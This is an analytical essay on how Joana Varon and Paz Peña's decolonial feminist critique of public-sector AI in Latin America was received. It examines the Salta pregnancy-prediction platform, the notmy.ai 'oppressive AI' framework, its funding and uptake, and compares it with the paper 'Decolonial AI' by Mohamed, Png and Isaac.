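# The reception and influence of Joana Varon's decolonial feminist critique of AI

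## What Varon and Peña argued, and the case they started from

Joana Varon is the founder and co-executive director of Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist organisation that has worked on technology and human rights since 2015. Between 2019 and 2022, she and Paz Peña, a Chilean researcher and independent consultant on technology and gender, published five works on two connected subjects: consent to the use of personal data, and the artificial intelligence that Latin American governments use to manage poor people. Peña and Varon argue that such systems continue older forms of domination, including colonial ones, and that removing bias from the software would leave that domination in place.

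In 2019 Varon was Coding Rights' executive director and an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center; according to Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2025*, she now shares the directorship with Mariana Tamari. Peña co-wrote all five works, and in a directory profile, A+ Alliance's *Joana Varon*, Varon calls her own work collective. The works came out in this order:

- March 2019: "Consent to Our Data Bodies", on what feminist theories of consent can offer data protection.
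- Later in 2019: GISWatch's *Decolonising AI* (2019), an essay in the report series Global Information Society Watch, which the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of internet-rights groups, produces.
- From 2021: notmy.ai, a website and research project on AI in the public sector. Coding Rights' *Not My A.I* (2021) is its main report, from August of that year. APC's *Coding Rights* page lists the research under March 2022, and Feminist Internet Research Network's *Not My AI* (2022) is a later edition from December, so citations of the same research carry different years.
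- December 2021: an article in the journal Internet Policy Review, which returns to consent.
- October 2022: Varon and Peña (2022), in *Not My A.I*, summarise findings of the project for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy.

Varon and Peña write about coloniality, the patterns of power that colonial rule set up and that persist after it formally ended. Decolonial work aims to expose and undo these patterns in institutions, knowledge and technology; Varon and Peña also use the term "anti-colonial". They follow the theorist Sayak Valencia in using "transfeminism" to mean a feminism that rejects a fixed idea of "woman" and opposes exclusion by gender, race, class or migration. The "matrix of domination" is the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's term for the way race, class, gender and other forms of oppression interlock, so that a poor Indigenous girl faces racism, sexism and poverty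 together. They take the phrase "digital welfare state" from Philip Alston, a former UN rapporteur on extreme poverty. It means a state that uses data and automated systems to run, target and police social benefits.

### The Salta platform

*Decolonising AI* (Peña and Varon, 2019) begins with a database of about 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19 in Salta, a province in northern Argentina. The provincial Ministry of Early Childhood used the database, with machine-learning software from Microsoft, to predict which of them would become pregnant as teenagers. A companion system predicted who would drop out of school. The ministry called the combined system the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social (Technological Platform for Social Intervention).

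*Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) describes the case in detail. Field agents visited homes, interviewed residents and recorded GPS positions. The records covered age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability, household size, whether the head of the household had left school and whether the bathroom had hot water. The ministry did not seek data from boys or men, and the data set apparently had no entries on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence. UNICEF and two charities took part. One of the charities was the Fundación CONIN, whose founder, the paediatrician Abel Albino, campaigned against abortion, contraceptives and sex education in schools.

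Few people outside the province had heard of the platform until 11 April 2018, when Salta's governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, described it on television. He said that one could see five or six years ahead, with a name and an address, which girl was "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. Congress was opening hearings on legalising abortion that week, and Urtubey opposed legalisation. Within days, a group of feminists, including the Salta anthropologist Ana Pérez Declercq, published an open letter against the system.

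Computer scientists objected too. The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires examined a description of the method that a Microsoft employee had posted online. In LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), a critique that the laboratory first issued in 2018, the main statistical fault is easy to follow. Pregnant girls were a minority in the data, so the developer balanced the two groups with a standard technique that generates many slightly altered copies of the minority's records. He made the copies before he split the data into one part for training the model and another for testing it. Near-copies of the same girl could therefore land on both sides, and the model could pass the test by memorising. LIAA concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy. According to WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm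 That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022), the developers had claimed correct predictions 98.2 per cent of the time. (The governor's 86 per cent was a different quantity, a likelihood that he attached to an individual girl.)

LIAA also warned that families hide some pregnancies and end others in secret, so a survey may miss more of them in some parts of society than in others. It further objected that the survey recorded each girl's circumstances on the day of the interview, after any pregnancy it counted had begun, whereas a forecast five or six years ahead needs data from five or six years earlier. LIAA's criticisms all assume that the ministry used the method in the posted description, the only technical document available to outsiders. Luciana Ferrer, who co-wrote the critique, stated that condition when she spoke to the Argentine press.

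The platform's fate is hard to establish. In September 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation urged the ministry to publish a technical report and document the system's effects, but according to Hagerty and colleagues it did neither. Peña and Varon wrote in 2019 that the platform was still running and had spread to three more Argentine provinces, La Rioja, Chaco and Tierra del Fuego, and to La Guajira in Colombia. The Colombian claim looks less secure than the others, because their source is an item in Salta's official gazette about an official mission to La Guajira, and Hagerty and colleagues describe sharing the system with Colombia and plans to deploy it there. By 2021 Coding Rights had found a Brazilian version, Projeto Horus, whose first test site was the city of Campina Grande. In 2022 WIRED could not determine whether Salta had ever suspended the programme, and found no official figures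 on its accuracy or results. Hagerty and colleagues could not settle these questions in 2023 either.

*Incident 188*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms from AI, gives the day of the broadcast as the incident date, but the platform was older. Coding Rights dates the pilot to 2015, and the Microsoft employee posted his description in November 2017. These dates bear on Peña and Varon's gravest charge, that algorithmic prediction gave opponents of abortion a "perfect excuse" to call legalisation unnecessary. On that reasoning, if the state can predict pregnancies, it can prevent them, and then nobody needs an abortion. Hagerty and colleagues take Peña and Varon to mean that the designers built the platform to counter the bill. That reading is doubtful, because the pilot began three years before the hearings. The milder claim, that the platform was useful to the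 bill's opponents once the debate had begun, fits the governor's television appearance well enough, though Albino did not mention the technology when he testified against the bill in July 2018.

### From one platform to a general argument

Peña and Varon see the same logic in predictive policing across the region and in Alerta Infancia, a Chilean system that scores children's risk of harm. The state gathers data on poor people, predicts a social problem and intervenes before it occurs. Three features of these systems trouble them.

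The systems force an identity on people. A girl whom the platform marks as a future teenage mother cannot change the label, and officials treat her according to it. Neither the people affected nor outside specialists have any part in designing the systems, so the designers answer to nobody. Pérez Declercq told WIRED that this mattered in Salta because families relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk, which made it risky to refuse its survey.

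Peña and Varon also worry about who builds these systems. They describe "neoliberal consortiums", in which a government develops a system with, or buys it from, companies or universities that bring market values into public policy. They say this needs more investigation, and Salta does not fit the description neatly. Microsoft was involved, but so were UNICEF and a charity whose founder's concerns were Catholic and pronatalist. Hagerty and colleagues trace the platform to puericultura, a style of eugenics centred on mothers that a Paris physician first popularised. Argentine doctors and health officials adopted it in the early twentieth century and put mothers under close medical and moral supervision. The two explanations can both be true, and eugenics in Argentina was closely tied to colonial ideas of race. Still, Peña and Varon describe a logic that is "being exported to Latin America",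 and a good part of what happened in Salta seems to have had much older roots in Argentina itself.

Better data might have resolved much of the laboratory's case. Splitting the data before copying it is a simple fix, and a study that followed girls over several years would provide the right kind of evidence. Hidden pregnancies are a harder problem, which LIAA called insurmountable for the data in question. But Ferrer's objection was to a bad model. She told the business paper El Cronista, in *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas*, that careful work could do better, provided that the algorithm was public and people thought hard about how to use the result.

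Peña and Varon's objection would apply even if the predictions were accurate. A platform that predicted every pregnancy correctly would still keep files only on girls. It would also still treat pregnancy as something about the girl, even though, as Coding Rights later pointed out, some of the youngest in the database could only have become pregnant through sexual violence. An accurate list of poor girls is also more effective for surveillance than an inaccurate one. A defender of prediction could reply that a ministry with an accurate list could offer those girls contraception and schooling that they would welcome. Peña and Varon do not address this argument. Their answer would presumably depend on who had asked for the list and whether a girl could get the help without being on it.

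Peña and Varon are just as doubtful about changing who writes the software. Many critics of AI had called for more diverse teams because a system reflects its makers' values. Peña and Varon agree that it does, but they don't think diverse teams are enough. Drawing on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, they argue that a society's way of producing technology shapes what its technicians make, so critics should examine whose interests that production serves. On this view, a more diverse team with the same contract from the same ministry would have built much the same platform. They then bring in colonialism, chiefly by citing Abeba Birhane on treating people as raw data, and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias on the colonial roots of appropriating data for profit. In this short essay, they assert the link to colonialism but don't develop it. They explain clearly how the Salta platform was sexist and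 hard on the poor, but explain much less fully how it was colonial.

Varon and Peña also want to go beyond human rights law, though in 2019 they barely explained why. They wrote that decolonial feminism protects social and environmental justice as well as rights. Three years later, they acknowledged that universal rights set important goals but objected that people do not have equal access to them. A framework that starts from what everyone is owed can leave out the power relations that decide who gets it. The notmy.ai report makes a similar complaint about the many published codes of AI ethics, which agree on privacy, fairness and transparency but leave out power. Coding Rights would begin with other questions, such as why anyone should build the system at all, who asked for it, and who profits. Others were already asking similar questions. In May 2018, Valeria Milanes, a lawyer at the Argentine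 Association for Civil Rights, told El Cronista that governments should first ask whether they really need to automate a decision.

Peña and Varon use a card game modeled on a tarot deck for the constructive half of their argument. Coding Rights developed the game, the Oracle for Transfeminist Futures, with MIT's Co-Design Studio. In *The Future Is TransFeminist*, Varon (2020) names the scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock and the illustrator Clara Juliano as her partners in it. The cards carry values that came out of workshops with feminists in Latin America, North America and Europe, among them autonomy, consent, empathy and pleasure. Players use them to imagine what technologies people usually excluded from the industry might design. Peña and Varon also suggest taking one or two values from the deck, judging how an existing AI project ranks against them, and proposing something better. They give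 no scale for the ranking and do not try it on the Salta case, so in the essay the Oracle remains a way to start a discussion.

The game also shows that in 2019 they still wanted an "emancipatory" AI with transfeminist values built in. By 2021, the last question on their list was whether anyone should develop or deploy a given system at all, which leaves much more room to reject it.

### Four kinds of uptake

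Uptake means any documented use of a work by other people. Its forms are worth keeping apart, because they are evidence of different things.

A grant shows that a funder thought a project was worth paying for, but not that anyone learned from the findings, since funders usually provide the money before there are any.

A citation shows that a later author at least knew of a work, but it may concern a fact rather than the work's theory. Hagerty and colleagues credit Peña and Varon with bringing the Salta platform to the attention of English-speaking readers, but explain the platform through the history of eugenics. The WIRED article quotes the same sentence about the "perfect excuse" and describes Peña and Varon as writing it "at the time", although their essay came out the year after the controversy. Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio wrote that article too, so both mentions come from one set of readers.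 Republication is weaker evidence of influence than citation. Rising Voices, a project of the citizen-media network Global Voices, reprinted the essay in January 2020 under an arrangement with APC to reprint reports from the same GISWatch volume.

People apply the work when they use the notmy.ai categories or the Oracle cards on a case of their own. This is evidence that others can use the ideas, and it is stronger evidence when those people have no tie to the authors. The Oracle workshop that Coding Rights held in a São Paulo subway station in 2025 shows only that the organisation still uses its own game. Even an independent application may result only in a paper that no officials read.

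A changed decision is the strongest evidence of influence and the hardest to find. If a ministry withdrew a system, a good case for crediting Varon and Peña would show that the withdrawal came after their work, point to some trace of that work in what officials wrote or said, and give a reason to think that other critics had not been enough. Salta would fail on the last point even if an order closing the platform were found, because the open letter, the laboratory's critique and the Web Foundation's advice all came before "Decolonising AI".

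## Oppressive AI: who funded and used the notmy.ai framework

Of Varon and Peña's ideas, oppressive AI is the easiest for other people to use, because it comes as a checklist. They give no one-sentence definition. In their report for the Feminist Internet Research Network, a public-sector AI system is oppressive if it falls under some or all of seven categories, which describe ways of reinforcing existing relations of power. They come closest to a rule in their conclusion: a system is "pretty likely" to be oppressive if its purpose is not to expose the powerful and its future users had no part in developing it. (In Salta the users were ministry officials. Peña and Varon must mean the people on the receiving end, since they also ask whether the developers belong to the group that the system targets.)

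Peña and Varon acknowledge that their categories come mostly from research on the United States. For surveillance of the poor, they rely on Virginia Eubanks, who traced automated welfare tools to a long line of American institutions for monitoring and punishing poor people. For embedded racism, they cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of three commercial facial-recognition systems, which made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men.

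Varon had done some of the research on gender herself. In 2021, she and Mariah Rafaela Silva studied Brazilian agencies that use facial recognition to control access to public services. The agencies disclosed little about the software's accuracy and nothing about which groups it failed, so they could not know who was being denied access.

Colonial extractivism covers both data and minerals, including lithium from Argentina, Bolivia and Chile and tin and gold from the Amazon. Precarious labour is what Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call "ghost work", the badly paid labelling and cleaning of data that machine learning depends on. Peña and Varon want transparency about the people, institutions and places behind a system as well as its code.

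They conclude that the Salta platform and Projeto Horus, its Brazilian version, tick "all the boxes", but they do not argue each criterion separately, and doing so gives a more mixed result.

| Category | Question for the assessor | Salta and Projeto Horus |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | Does the state turn poverty into data for watching and sorting people? | Clear. Salta surveyed poor families, and the Brazilian ministry listed welfare databases as its sources. |
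| Embedded racism | Does the system reproduce racial exclusion? | Not shown. Salta recorded ethnicity and country of origin, but there are no results by group. |
| Patriarchal by design | Does it build in sexism, heterosexual norms or a strict male-female binary? | Clear on sexism. Salta kept files only on girls and young women. |
| Colonial extractivism | Who takes data and raw materials, from whom, and who profits? | Partly shown. A foreign company supplied the software, but its use of the data is unknown. |
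| Automation of neoliberal policies | Does the software help to ration or narrow social benefits? | Partly shown. One stated aim in Brazil was to "optimize resources". |
| Precarious labour | Does the system depend on insecure, badly paid work? | Not shown. |
| Lack of transparency | Can outsiders see how it works and who answers for it? | Clear. Salta's ministry did not publish the technical report that outsiders had urged, and Brazil's said it had no information on the margin of error. |

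The best part of the case study is the Brazilian evidence, which Coding Rights obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Under the 2019 agreement between the Ministry of Citizenship and Microsoft, neither side paid the other and Microsoft disclaimed responsibility for any harm. Peña and Varon could not establish whether the company had access to the welfare records or trained its own models on them. An interview with a Microsoft representative fell through after they sent their questions. The charge of extractivism therefore rests on an opportunity to take data, without proof that Microsoft took any. They give no evidence of precarious labour in either country.

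### The 24 projects

These cases came from a wider mapping, for which Peña and Varon did desk research and sent a questionnaire through digital-rights networks. By April 2021 they had found 24 projects in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay. They sorted the projects into education, the judicial system, policing, public health and social benefits. Several were pilots or at an early stage. Anyone can propose another project through an online form, anonymously if they prefer.

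APC publicised the result by announcing that "in 24 of the projects mapped" the research had found likely harm to gender equality. That suggests that the researchers gathered a pool of projects and then judged 24 of them harmful. In fact they set out to map projects with likely harmful implications, so likely harm was a condition of entry. The number can't show what share of government AI in the region is harmful, and Peña and Varon make clear that the list is not comprehensive. For a sense of scale, Derechos Digitales' *Feminist reflections for the development of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions a Chilean inventory with 219 systems in operation. (Derechos Digitales is a digital-rights organisation founded in Chile.)

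The evidence also varies in depth. Peña and Varon wrote full case studies only of the Salta platform, its Brazilian version and Chile's child-risk system. *Contribuição da Coding Rights à Consulta Pública da CJSUBIA* (Varon, 2022), a submission to the Brazilian Senate, gives the same total of 24 but leaves Mexico off the list of countries.

In that submission she also reports a survey that, unlike the mapping, counts AI use out of a known total. Coding Rights asked 45 Brazilian federal bodies whether they were using or testing AI, and by October 2021, 23 had said they were. The survey shows how common these systems had become before Brazil had rules for them, but it did not measure harm.

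### Testing the categories

A good checklist should distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones. Peña and Varon report testing theirs only on systems they already thought likely to do harm. Salta and Horus ticked every box, and Chile's system ticked "most of the boxes".

For *Towards a feminist framework for AI development*, a 2022 guide written for Derechos Digitales, Juliana Guerra interviewed the Mexican researcher Marisol Flores Garrido, who described using machine learning to find spatial patterns in the forced disappearance of women. Such a project would run on hardware made from contested minerals. It might also use tools that depend on ghost work, and it might have to keep its records secret to protect families. It could easily meet three of the notmy.ai framework's seven criteria for oppressive AI, yet few feminists would call it oppressive.

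That project differs from Salta in its purpose and in who controls it. Peña and Varon mention both in their conclusion and in their guiding questions, but neither is one of the seven categories. Minerals and hidden labour are categories, but they lie behind so much of modern computing that they hardly distinguish one system from another. These harms are no less real for being common, but the two categories would give little help to a ministry choosing between systems.

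Two assessors using the framework would probably agree on whether a state keeps files on poor people or publishes its error rates. They would find it harder to agree on neoliberalism, which Peña and Varon see in Salta, while Hagerty and colleagues see an older tradition of eugenics there. Assessors would also have to decide whether recording ethnicity is enough to count as embedded racism, or whether they need a measured disparity. Peña and Varon set no thresholds or weights, and they report no trial in which two people scored the same system separately.

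They would probably reply that they never intended the framework as a measuring instrument. They call it a work in progress, "not written in stone", and invite users to adapt it to each context. This is reasonable for a workshop or a campaign, where a disagreement over one box can start a useful conversation. But they also propose checking AI for oppression before anyone develops or deploys it. A check that could stop a public project would need to give roughly the same answer whoever carried it out.

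### Who paid

Much of the money can be traced to the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that supports research in developing countries. In *Consent to our Data Bodies*, Peña and Varon (2019) credit support from the campaign group Privacy International through an IDRC-funded project. APC also names the Ford Foundation as a funder.

Coding Rights' *WHY IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE A FEMINIST ISSUE?* names only APC as a supporter of notmy.ai. But APC led the Feminist Internet Research Network, and IDRC funded that network from 2018 to 2022, according to APC's *International Development Research Centre (IDRC)*, a list of work the centre has supported.

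The Feminist AI Research Network, a different network with a similar name, funded Varon's "Compost Engineers" in 2024. The organisation Women at the Table leads it with two technical universities, one in Mexico and one in Costa Rica, and IDRC supports it too.

Varon also had backing through fellowships. She is a former Mozilla media fellow, and by 2022 she was a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center as well as being affiliated with Berkman Klein. Carr Center fellows and staff commented on a version of the research. Harvard Kennedy School published the 2022 summary paper through the Carr Center, where Varon was a fellow, so its publication is weak evidence of independent interest.

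The dates suggest that these programmes' interest in feminist research preceded the ideas they funded. APC launched the Feminist Internet Research Network in 2018, before Peña and Varon had published any of these works, and based it on an earlier study commissioned by IDRC and a set of feminist principles for the internet. GenderIT describes the focus of the network's third cycle as the making of a feminist internet, which is much broader than oppressive AI.

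The language of IDRC's Incubating Feminist AI project sounds closer to Varon and Peña's. In the final report on the project's work in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2021 to 2024, Ricaurte Quijano describes "decolonial, intersectional feminist perspectives" on AI. But many others were using the same vocabulary by then. For her 2022 guide, Guerra could also draw on a decolonial AI manifesto, the Design Justice Network's principles and the book *Data Feminism*.

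In 2022 the Feminist AI Research Network financed a project by Virginia Brussa and María Paz Hermosilla, who held workshops with public officials and activists in Rosario, Argentina, and revised a planning form for public-sector data science. Their version adds ways for the public to take part and a plan for governing each project. Peña and Varon would presumably welcome both additions. But Hermosilla had also co-written the developers' 2019 report on Chile's child-risk system, which Peña and Varon criticise at length. The network evidently accepted people on both sides, so a grant from it was not an endorsement of the framework.

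*Compost engineers and sus saberes lentos* (Varon and Egaña Rojas, 2024), funded by a feminist AI network, went beyond disagreeing with another grantee and questioned the term "artificial intelligence" itself. It traces the term's imagery to Western science fiction, drawing on the critic John Rieder, who found colonial fantasies in the genre. In one of these fantasies, explorers know that people live in a land but act as if it were empty.

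Varon and Egaña Rojas look to fungi, soil and symbiosis for an alternative. They interviewed a biotechnologist, an artist-technologist and the director of a rural station for art, science and agroecology. They end by proposing a prototype, the "compost engineers' regenerative systems", meant to reconnect people with how living systems make decisions.

Their account of what is wrong with AI repeats much of the earlier checklist, including surveillance, extraction, hidden labour and heterosexual norms. In 2021 these features marked particular government systems as oppressive, but by 2024 Varon was treating them as characteristics of AI in general. This avoids the difficulty of telling good systems from bad ones, but it also leaves little for an assessment of any particular system to determine.

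### Who used it

Guerra did the most new work with the ideas. She interviewed seven women who work in AI or data science in Latin America and asked whether anyone could develop AI that does not reproduce oppression. She lists the oppressive AI categories among her sources and quotes Peña and Varon's guiding questions, including whether a system is needed at all.

Her guide does not follow the seven categories, however. It has five stages for a community and a development team to work through together:

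1. Identify what the community needs.
2. Decide whether AI is the best way to meet that need.
3. Agree on roles, timing and commitments.
4. Look for risks and conflicts.
5. Choose the tools, data and services.

In the second stage, the team uses one of Peña and Varon's questions to decide whether AI is the best answer. If it is not, the team looks for another, which may involve no digital technology. Guerra also makes participation central, while the seven categories omit it. But she writes that the guide is "not applicable to large-scale AI systems". She wrote it for small developers, students, social movements and community groups, whereas Peña and Varon wrote their framework to challenge governments.

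Guerra's organisation, Derechos Digitales, already had ties to the project. Peña had been its director of advocacy for eight years, and it later published a piece by Varon on science fiction and AI (Derechos Digitales, 2024). The guide had support from the Latin American hub of the Feminist AI Research Network, so IDRC money helped fund both the framework and its adaptation. Guerra might well have arrived at the same questions without notmy.ai, since Patricio Velasco and Jamila Venturini had concluded from four case studies for Derechos Digitales that Latin American governments seldom assess whether they need the technology they propose.

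*Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) gave the project more official visibility. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain produced this collection of case studies for the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal, which commissioned it in collaboration with a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The profile of Coding Rights describes notmy.ai as a toolkit still in development and lists the five areas of the mapping. Leslie and colleagues don't apply the categories to any system. They also profile GobLab, the Chilean university laboratory that helped to develop the child-risk system, and thank it as a research partner. Including Coding Rights in the collection clearly did not mean taking its side in the dispute with GobLab, or the reverse.

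Other appearances are less substantial. In November 2022 the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, reposted the abstract of Coding Rights' Carr Center paper with a link and no comment. A 2024 scholarly article cites notmy.ai's Spanish-language page on the Salta platform, accessed in June 2023, and notes that the address returned an error by October, though the page may only have moved.

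In 2024 the diagram of the seven categories appeared in a policy brief for T20 Brasil, part of the network of think tanks that advises the G20. The brief calls for public funding for small AI models under community control and a ban on police use of biometric systems. It draws on a Coding Rights study, and Coding Rights publishes the brief on its website, so this looks like the organisation's own advocacy rather than use by outsiders.

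### Effects on policy

In June 2022 Varon also sent the framework to a commission of jurists that was drafting a replacement for several AI bills in the Brazilian Senate, and said she hoped it would inspire the new text. She argued that a system aimed at marginalised communities is very probably harmful until someone proves otherwise. According to APC, she spoke jointly with the organisation in February 2023 at a regional consultation in Mexico City on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement.

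Both were consultations, so her contributions show effort and access. Showing influence on the Brazilian bill would require evidence that the commission cited Coding Rights or adopted one of its distinctive ideas, such as the presumption of harm. It is unclear whether the commission did either, or whether anyone has applied the categories to a new system in 2025 or 2026.

In their report, Peña and Varon do not credit the framework with changing a government's decision, and neither does APC in publicising it. The closest candidate is the end of Projeto Horus. Critics had been attacking the Salta platform for more than a year when the Brazilian ministry signed its agreement with Microsoft in September 2019, yet the agreement mentions only the "experience and intelligence" that Microsoft had gained there. It lapsed after six months. In December 2020, before notmy.ai existed, the ministry told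 Coding Rights that its early-childhood programme was not using the technology, and supplied no results from the trial. "Decolonising AI" already existed, but nothing in the ministry's reply, as Peña and Varon quote it, suggests that officials had read it.

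## Decolonial AI: Varon beside Mohamed, Png and Isaac and other Global South critics

A year after "Decolonising AI", Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac (2020) published "Decolonial AI" in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Png at the University of Oxford. They asked AI researchers to use colonial history to foresee the harm that their own systems might do. Varon and Peña borrowed from the paper the following year but had a different aim.

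### Three forms of algorithmic coloniality

Mohamed and colleagues take the idea of coloniality from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. He held that colonial power outlived colonial rule through its control of authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They look for the same continuity in algorithms and sort it into three forms:

- Algorithmic oppression: automated systems help one social group to subordinate another. The examples include predictive policing in New Delhi and Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme.
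- Algorithmic exploitation: companies and institutions take unfair advantage of people, many of them already marginalised. This covers ghost work and "beta-testing", in which an organisation tries out unfinished software on people in places with weak legal protection.
- Algorithmic dispossession: policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. This covers international AI rules that rich countries largely write, and development projects that offer AI as an answer to poverty.

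The paper's evidence is uneven. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows that they thought ignored their priorities, so the governments made that complaint themselves. The paper's account of Cambridge Analytica, a British data firm, is weaker. Mohamed and colleagues describe the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017 as trials for later use in American and British elections. But Kenya voted after the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016, so only the Nigerian election could have been a trial for those.

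Mohamed and colleagues explain ghost work mainly through history. They connect the low pay and weak protection of data labellers, many of whom live in former colonies, with colonial rule, while granting that the work also brings income and flexible hours. A company may choose such a place simply because labour is cheap. This is compatible with the theory, since coloniality refers to patterns that persist whatever anyone intends, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the company has much the same reason to hire there whatever made the labour cheap.

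Mohamed, Png and Isaac propose three tactics. The first is a "critical technical practice", a term from the computer scientist Philip Agre. Researchers would question their assumptions while they build a system instead of leaving ethics to a review at the end.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac also propose "reverse tutelage", in which the metropole (the centre of an empire, or here of the AI industry) learns from the periphery. In their most concrete example, a modest one, software scored comments for toxicity, people affected by it exposed its faults, and its developers documented improvements in later versions.

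Mohamed, Png and Isaac also want researchers to replace benevolence with solidarity and to support groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation. They say little about how such a group could overrule a company.

### Reform or refusal

Mohamed and colleagues write for AI researchers and count themselves among them. In much of their advice on fairness measures, documentation and designing systems with communities, they assume that someone will build the system. They want communities to be able to contest and reverse a technology, but they don't make refusal the starting point.

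Varon and Peña wrote *Artificial intelligence and consent* (2021) for people concerned with data protection, and much of their other work is for activists. They say that Chile's child-risk system has no bias to correct and no fairness to reach, and that nobody should consider developing such a system unless it deserves to be built. But they end by asking how collective decisions might lead to "other kinds of AI systems". The disagreement is mostly about whether to start by asking if a system should be built at all.

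Each approach has a practical weakness. Stopping a ministry's project takes political power that Varon and Peña don't have, whereas a researcher can document a data set without anyone's permission. But a company can adopt most of the reforms and still sell the same systems to the same ministries. The South African scholar Rachel Adams has warned that governments and industry can turn decolonial thought into a tool of mild reform. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, takes up her warning and adds that reverse tutelage can become a story about a generous North "allowing" the South to take part. He still accepts reverse tutelage, provided that any affected group can do the teaching, wherever it lives.

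The two approaches differ more sharply on gender. Mohamed and colleagues mention it often, and their examples include a recruitment tool that discriminated against women and airport scanners that flagged trans passengers. But none of their three forms of coloniality is specifically about gender. The Salta platform would count as algorithmic oppression in their scheme, but applying that definition wouldn't require anyone to ask why the database held only girls. Varon and Peña ask this almost at once because they begin with feminist arguments about consent.

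Both papers use Paola Ricaurte, Payal Arora, Virginia Eubanks, and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. Less predictably, the paper from DeepMind and Oxford draws heavily on Latin American decolonial theory, through Quijano and the Argentine Walter Mignolo, while Varon and Peña cite neither. They rely more on Patricia Hill Collins and on Brazilian writers about race, such as the historian Beatriz Nascimento, who saw the favela as a continuation of the *quilombo*, a settlement of people who had escaped slavery. Neither paper cites María Lugones, the Argentine philosopher who extended Quijano's theory to gender, though her work seems to suit both.

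Varon and Peña use the Brazilian sources to add some of the steps missing from the argument in "Decolonising AI". Colonisers used racism to justify taking land and labour, which left lasting inequality between racial groups. People of African descent are still poorer than average in several Latin American countries. A system that treats poverty as a family's own problem therefore leaves out the origin of much of that poverty.

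This is a good argument about the origins of poverty, but it does not show that the software itself is colonial. To support that claim, Varon and Peña point out that racism and the algorithms both rank people on a scale. However, a hospital that treats the sickest patients first also ranks people. The important questions are who chose the scale and what happens to those at the bottom.

### The citation record

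Varon's work cites Mohamed and colleagues, but their paper's long reference list includes neither Varon nor Peña. They submitted the paper in January 2020, soon after "Decolonising AI" came out. The omission could have many reasons, and nothing in the paper indicates which is right.

In their December 2021 article, Varon and Peña cite the 2020 paper by Mohamed, Png and Isaac and summarise its three forms. They then describe Latin American welfare systems as "oppression, exploitation and dispossession" that governments and companies present as innovation. The paper's influence on the article is fairly small, since Varon and Peña organise their own cases by what goes wrong with consent and never sort them into the three forms.

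Numbers are a poor guide to how far each work has travelled:

| Work | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Decolonial AI" (2020) | 87th in Altmetric's top 100 for 2020 | Online discussion and sharing, not scholarly citation |
| All nine papers listed for William Isaac | 298 citations in OpenAlex data, undated | One author's total, which includes work on other subjects |
| "Artificial intelligence and consent" (2021) | 1 citation in EconPapers, September 2025 | Citations within an index of economics |

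The ranking comes from RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021), part of a series on widely discussed research, and the OpenAlex total comes from Rankless' *William Isaac*, an author profile. Varon and Peña's single citation is almost no evidence of how widely they are read and isn't comparable with the 298, because few of the people likely to cite a feminist article on data protection publish in economics. The Social Science Research Council's citation library lists both Mohamed and colleagues' paper and Peña and Varon's 2019 study of consent, which shows only that a librarian or editor thought each worth including.

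Later authors' use of the works is more informative. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, calls the 2020 paper "seminal" and says a "flowering" of research began with it. He works at IBM Research, so he is the kind of reader Mohamed and colleagues had in mind. He extends their idea of the metropole to alignment, the training that makes a language model behave according to chosen values. In his view, a company behaves like a colonial power when it treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and lets nobody else adjust the model. His remedy, both philosophical and technical, is open models that communities can adapt, with a design for the software to do it.

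Writers sometimes discuss Varon and Peña's most distinctive case, the Salta platform, without citing them for it. Mollema cites Ricaurte when he uses the platform as an example of how AI makes poor people's lives more precarious. In *Calling for a feminist revolt to decolonise data and algorithms*, Vargas-Solar (2022) combines feminism with a critique of data colonialism and also uses Sayak Valencia, but she relies on Ricaurte and on Couldry and Mejias, and cites neither Varon and Peña nor Mohamed and colleagues. Evidently a writer could reach a similar position by 2022 without either work. It is unclear how many authors since 2024 have used both.

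### Other critics from the Global South

"Global South" usually means the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia. Varon has much in common with other critics who write from or about these countries, but differs from each of them on at least one point.

Ricaurte, who works at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, is the critic whose views are closest to Varon's. Varon and Peña take from her the argument that data-driven government rests on three mistaken assumptions: that data reflect reality, that analysing them yields the best knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. In *AI, Ethics, and Coloniality* she objects, much as Varon and Peña do on notmy.ai, to ethical codes that powerful organisations write without addressing their own power. But her later article *Ensamblajes algorítmicos del poder* places human rights at the core of AI governance,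 whereas Varon and Peña treat them as an important goal but an inadequate framework.

Varon and Peña want communities involved from the moment someone first thinks of a system. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, is warier of participation. In a 2022 paper that Mollema discusses, she and her co-authors warned that industry can co-opt participation and that participation cannot replace democratic decisions. Mohamed and Isaac were among the co-authors, so they had evidently grown more cautious about participation, one of their own remedies.

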